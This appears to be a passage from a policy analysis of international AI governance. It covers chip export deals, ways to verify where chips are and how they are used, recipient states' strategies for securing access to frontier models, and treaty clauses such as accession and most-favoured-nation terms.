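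The UAE chip deal probably meets all three conditions. A common agreement on advanced chips would need American consent, and the United States gains from trading each exemption for something it wants. Other recipients would struggle to compensate the United States for giving up these trades, since few could match the UAE's investments or military help. The chips should stay useful for several years, and the United States can extend the arrangement to newer ones.

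The deal did not necessarily cause the lack of a common agreement. The United States gave up its worldwide formula for chip exports in the same month it agreed on the framework with the UAE. It may already have preferred separate bargains so strongly that no common agreement was possible, in which case the deal was more a result of the problem than a cause.

Model access works differently. In early June 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to foreign organisations. The US government has reason to prefer deciding on such access case by case, so the first condition probably holds. But a French power company loses nothing if a Spanish one gets the same model, and may even be safer because their grids are connected. Allies could offer to help with testing or share intelligence about attacks, but it is hard to say whether this would win American consent.

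The grant of access fails the third condition. Anthropic launched a stronger Mythos model a week later and expected other developers to catch up with the original within a year. A country is unlikely to reject a treaty to keep access to a nearly obsolete model. The American practice of deciding who gets each new model could last much longer, but it does not depend on an agreement with anyone.

### Could safety rules be common and access bilateral?

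Governments might still agree on safety and leave access to separate deals, as they have in aviation since 1944. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose something similar for democracies, with common standards for transparency and incident reporting and mutual recognition of safety tests. They would also give members preferential access to chips, so safety and access would not be fully separate.

The hardest part is agreeing on tests. Experts already disagree about whether the best Chinese models are nearly level with American ones or most of a year behind, and danger is harder to measure than general ability. Even a reliable test would not separate safety from access as neatly as it does for aircraft. Passing a safety check doesn't give other countries a reason to fear an aircraft, but if a test finds that a model is excellent at discovering security flaws, that is why a foreign bank would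 want it and why the US government might withhold it.

Incident reporting looks easier because governments can warn each other without agreeing on who should get what. They would need a shared definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it, and companies would have to tell their governments promptly.

Inspection could take a long time to develop. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was thirteen years old before it had a model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no comparable agency yet, although researchers have started to work out what one could check.

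### What inspectors could verify

Checking where chips are is the most practical starting point. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate three as highly effective: visiting the site, asking at short notice for randomly chosen chips to be sent back, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

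The signal test works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server, since the signal had to travel both ways. A late reply is harder to interpret because the network may be slow. The test is cheap and no one has to enter the building, but it cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse.

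Site visits also have weaknesses. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels to fool inspectors, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. They also want independent auditors to do some of the checking because BIS is short of money, but there is no system yet for accrediting them.

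They designed these checks for American export controls and suggest that a later international agreement could use them. A treaty would also have to deal with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track nearly all new chips, because so few factories make them, but expect hidden data centres to be a much bigger problem. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which they cite, covers only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A more thorough search would find more of these chips, but if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to find ever smaller sites.

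Verifying what a chip is doing is harder still. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least developed. Cloud companies already record customers' use and power consumption. In cooperative settings, software has used such data to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against someone trying to hide the training. A treaty between rivals would probably need meters built into the chips, which could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers started now, the meters would be widespread enough for a treaty sometime between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the meters into every chip.

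*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which does not require changing the chips. A recorder on the connection between a data centre and the outside world would save the time and a short digital fingerprint of everything that went in or out. An inspector could later ask the operator to demonstrate that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, which could make the method attractive to the United States and China. It would still work only at data centres the inspector knew about.

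Models already in use are easier to monitor if the company running them cooperates. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do after training, and finds that major providers already use the basic technology for 15. But he rates none as adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

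Common rules on where chips are and who owns them therefore seem feasible within a few years, though countries would still settle how many chips each gets through bilateral deals. Rivals are much less likely to agree on common rules for how they use their models, because neither side could yet be confident of detecting the other's violations.

| Difference | Older sectors | Frontier AI | Effect on lock-in |
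|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each listed nuclear good | One to three companies at many chip stages; more model developers | Strengthens it for chips, less for models |
| What each side gives | Often the same thing, such as routes for routes | Chips for capital, energy, minerals or policy | Strengthens it |
| Obsolescence | Equipment and agreements can last for decades | Chips last three to six years; the leading model changes within months | Weakens it, but long-lived data centres keep recipients dependent |
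| Withdrawal | Often a year's notice or more | Hours for a model; delivered chips stay | Weakens it in law, but distrust makes a common agreement harder |
| Ownership | Governments control routes and tariffs | Companies own most chips and models | Weakens it where companies want more customers; long contracts strengthen it |
| Substitutes | Few for scarce vaccines, more for reactors | Open-weight models some months behind; few for the best chips | Weakens it for ordinary uses of models |
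| Harm to third states | Small for air routes and tax, large for nuclear technology | Potentially large | Weakens it for safety rules, with little effect on access |

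## What recipient states can do and what terms they can ask for

Supplier states have good reasons to keep negotiating access to chips and models one country at a time. Recipient states can respond by signing import deals with several suppliers, negotiating as a group, building a frontier model together, or running open-weight models on their own hardware. They can also ask for clauses that would make their separate deals easier to join or merge later.

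### Several import deals

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most countries should import frontier AI because they have almost no chance of building it themselves. He recommends long-term framework agreements between governments and AI developers, which would supply the government directly and guarantee certain conditions to local companies. Ordinary API accounts are less dependable because the developer can change its prices or models. He considers the Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Britain the closest existing arrangement, although it had stalled when he wrote.

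The right protection depends on which risk worries the country. If a developer might raise its prices, the country should build software that works with several models and avoid data-centre contracts that tie it to one developer. If suppliers might divert scarce chips to their own projects, it should buy computing time from data centres in several countries. Leicht accepts that no contract can fully protect a country from a complete cut-off. He suggests preparing for one with secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally. Mistral, a French developer, could be a shared fallback for Europe.

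At best, a country that contracts with several suppliers gets the strongest models for little money upfront, though it has to keep paying. Having several suppliers also protects it well against high prices. The main objection is that it protects poorly against US government restrictions, because the strongest suppliers are nearly all American. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to delay a launch, so contracts with both companies would not have guaranteed access to the latest models.

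*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that recipient states have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. One of the two suppliers would probably be Chinese, and an American chip deal might not allow that.

### Bargaining as a group

Some recipient states have inputs that the United States needs. *The Future's Not Set*, a blog post by guywj replying to Leicht, proposes that they use these inputs together to negotiate access to frontier models. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, South Korea has advanced memory chips, and Japan has other semiconductor equipment. Canada and Norway could offer energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

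If this worked, members would get access to American models without paying to build their own. It would cost little public money, but members would risk a serious dispute with the United States, which could retaliate through security, finance or trade. guywj finds that ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in talks on export controls and invited more American pressure. A group could resist that pressure better than the Netherlands alone, but any threat to withhold supplies would also hurt its members' own companies.

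The leverage may not last either. Chatham House says it is unclear which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML and TSMC are now. It also warns countries to keep control of promising technology, citing Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014.

### Why members might leave

A bargaining group is stronger if every state stays, but the supplier can offer one member a better deal to leave. In an example with invented numbers, five states bargain together, and each gets access worth 10 if all five stay and less as members leave. The supplier approaches them one at a time.

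| States still in the group | Value of access to each | Offer that persuades one to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | No further offer needed |

The supplier gives the three states that leave 12, 7 and 4, and the remaining two 1 each, for a total of 25 instead of 50. Each state that left chose sensibly given what the others had done, but only the first ended up better off than if all five had stayed. A government that expects others to leave therefore has good reason to leave first.

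Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, sees the same danger for states that try to build a model together. He doubts that Britain would refuse an offer of large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and thinks Japan and South Korea are also unlikely to be reliable members. He proposes that members commit money, staff and infrastructure that they cannot take back if they leave. If each state in the example had paid a deposit of 5, the supplier's first offer would have to exceed 15.

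A separate deal is also less attractive if the supplier might tighten its rules later, as the United States did with Singapore. A government thinking of leaving the group should ask how long its better terms would last, though it may care more about getting data centres open before the next election.

guywj makes a reasonable case for trying joint bargaining before a joint model. Both need governments to stay together under American pressure, but bargaining is a much cheaper way to find out whether they can.

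### Building a model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool their chips, researchers and data. At best, the members would own a frontier model that no foreign government could switch off. They could also license it cheaply to their own companies and have more influence over global rules.

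A leading training run is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest computing cluster is projected to cost $20.6 billion. Each figure covers only one run or one cluster, and a leading developer may pay for several a year, along with staff and experiments. The project may therefore be less affordable for a group of rich countries than these figures suggest.

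Leicht estimates that a four-year programme would cost about $500 billion in total. He warns that his chip and data-centre numbers could be far off, though he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

| Item | Main assumption | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Political support | Energy subsidies and payments to affected people and regions | 80 |
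| Staff | 7 founders, 150 senior researchers and about 3,000 others | 65 |
| Existing AI companies | Buying roughly half the sector in member countries | 25 |
| Temporary computing capacity | Rented chips and government supercomputers | 25 |
| Electricity | Running costs, power generation and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | AI systems that write software, for the first 18 months | 3 |

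The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The largest, for 5–6 gigawatts of data centres, looks plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost $40 billion, so 5–6 gigawatts would cost up to $240 billion, and Leicht adds a premium for inexperienced builders in a crowded market. Some smaller items are rougher estimates. Leicht allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, 150 people would earn less than $5 billion in four years.

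In June, Leicht told Reed (2026) that he expected the project's cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. That would bring his estimate to about $600 billion by December 2026.

Rich democracies could raise this much, but Leicht doubts any treasury would agree to do so, because the project has no clear customers and the United States could obstruct it. The members would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. He suggests threatening to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington blocked the chips, partly so that Nvidia would lobby for the project. That would use up the leverage needed for joint bargaining, so a group could not easily pursue both strategies fully.

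The two proposals differ most on what happens if the model falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think the members would still gain better datasets, trained researchers and stronger domestic companies. Leicht thinks a model some months behind would be a failure, because if the United States kept its best models to itself, a weaker one would not be enough, and if it sold them freely, countries would do better to import them.

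Leicht's argument seems too strict for states that mainly want insurance against a cut-off. A model that could keep hospitals and tax offices running during one would be useful even if it were worse than the best American model. But such insurance hardly justifies spending $500 billion when open-weight models already provide some of it.

The blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it first appears. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who moved to California years ago, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

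### Open-weight models on local hardware

Running open-weight models domestically is the only one of the four strategies that most small states could carry out alone. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough order-of-magnitude estimates of the cost. Building enough computing capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost a small state between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a team to test and operate models would cost tens of millions a year.

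If a foreign supplier cut off access, the country could at best fall back on weaker AI. To do so, it would have to store the model weights itself and regularly practise switching to them. A copy on a foreign cloud service would not help much, since the supplier could withdraw that service too.

A country might fall back on a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. These would cost about $6.4 million at Leicht's implied price of roughly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre. A government with many users would need many times as much capacity.

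The main objection is that such a model may be too weak when a country needs it most. British and American government testers put Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The test measured attack rather than defence, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap in everyday use may be different. Kimi K3 would probably serve a country well for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but less well for defending against an attacker with a frontier model.

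States cannot count on future open models either. China could stop its companies from publishing their best weights, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he doubted the United States would welcome open models only four months behind the frontier, because terrorists could use them and they would undercut American companies' sales. Stored weights would still work if access to new models were cut off, but they would gradually become outdated.

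Britain has followed much of this approach, with a public AI supercomputer, an institute that tests models, and companies building an open-weight national model. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because it cannot buy a guarantee of continued access to American models. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost.

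### Why a supplier might accept terms

The United States also has something to gain from reliable agreements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if the country does not lead a coalition of democracies, it will face constant pressure to share sensitive technology through ad hoc bilateral deals. Its partners may also make arrangements with China or form blocs of their own. France and the UAE, for example, are planning a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

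The proposed loose network, with no formal international structure, would make cooperation easier to start, but it would give a recipient state little to rely on if the US government changed its policy.

Countries that do not trust a supplier may build their own alternative, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so despite its alliance with the United States, so a supplier's promises may not be enough to reassure recipients unless they are hard to break.

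### Clauses that affect fragmentation

An accession clause lets other states join an agreement after it has been signed. South Korea used one in 2024 to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which was founded by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore and includes a provision on AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention also allows new members, but states outside the Council that did not help negotiate it need an invitation and the unanimous consent of the existing parties. This requirement applies to every African state, because none took part in the negotiations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

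Existing members may resist open accession because they would lose their advantage over outsiders. Leicht would charge later members of his joint project more, which rewards governments for joining early but could exclude poorer ones. For chips, a clearer alternative would be to publish security conditions and admit any state that meets them.

A most-favoured-nation clause would extend the supplier's best terms to every partner. The supplier would resist it, and so might recipients that already get better terms than others. The American rule on chips for the UAE does nearly the opposite by naming the companies that benefit.

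Shared security and testing standards would let several suppliers accept the same inspection of a data centre, or several governments accept the same test of a model. These standards would also make deals easier to merge, much as similar inspection clauses did for nuclear agreements. Developers might object to giving testers more access, and governments may prefer their own rules. The San Francisco Declaration includes plans for a working group on AI security but does not set a standard.

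Recipient states have little binding national law to draw on. Schwab and colleagues examined rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments would therefore have few conflicting laws to reconcile, but they would also lack working systems that they could recognise in one another's jurisdictions.

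A notice clause gives a recipient time to find another supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states also ask for published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Security agencies would object most to the notice clause, because an attacker could keep using a dangerous model during the notice period. An agreement could allow immediate suspension in an emergency but require the supplier to explain the suspension within two weeks.

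Notice before leaving an agreement is different from notice before cutting off supplies. The Council of Europe convention requires a party to give at least three months' notice before leaving, but it does not guarantee access to any model. The published terms of the American chip deals do not require notice before new export controls.

An expiry date prevents old terms from continuing by default. The American rule for the UAE includes a limited one, an April 2027 deadline for two Emirati companies. Investors in data centres would probably prefer longer guarantees, and recipients may fear worse terms at renewal.

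Expiry dates would do more to promote a common agreement if several deals ended on the same day. Recipients could then negotiate together without any of them giving up a deal early. If the deals ended in different years, the supplier could renew them one at a time, as in the example of the five states.

Governments could also amend many deals at once through a single instrument, as they have done with tax treaties. States with unusually good deals would probably exclude those deals. For chips, governments would need deals with similar clauses and a promise from Washington to change its export rules to match.

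### A most-favoured-nation clause in practice

Suppose a supplier lets Recipient A import 100,000 chips a year, and A accepts two inspections a year. Recipient B then offers to accept monthly inspections in return for 150,000 chips a year. The supplier considers monthly inspections in one country worth up to 60,000 extra chips, so it would normally agree, but the result depends on the terms of A's deal.

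| Clause in A's deal | What B gets | What A gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 chips, monthly inspections | 100,000 chips, two inspections a year |
| Unconditional most-favoured-nation clause | 100,000 chips, two inspections a year | 100,000 chips, two inspections a year |
| Conditional most-favoured-nation clause | 150,000 chips, monthly inspections | A choice between B's terms and its own |

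With an unconditional clause, A could claim 50,000 more chips without accepting more inspections. To make the deal with B, the supplier would then have to provide 100,000 extra chips, which is more than the inspections in B are worth to it. The supplier refuses, and B settles for the same terms as A. B gets fewer chips and the supplier gets fewer inspections than they would have liked.

A conditional clause lets A have the larger quota only if it accepts monthly inspections too. The supplier can accept this because it gets more inspections in return for each increase. If A agrees, both countries have the same terms, and a third could join them without a new negotiation. If A doesn't want monthly inspections, it keeps its original deal.

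A can use the clause only if it knows what B received, so the supplier must publish its deals or at least show them to its other partners. The supplier could also describe B's benefit so narrowly that nobody else qualifies. In 1904, for example, Germany lowered its tariff on cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level, which helped Switzerland but not the Netherlands.

The clause also works badly when chips are scarce. If the supplier had only 250,000 chips to export, it could not give both recipients 150,000. A and B could more easily insist on equal treatment in matters that do not use up chips, such as how quickly the supplier decides on licences and how much notice it gives of rule changes.
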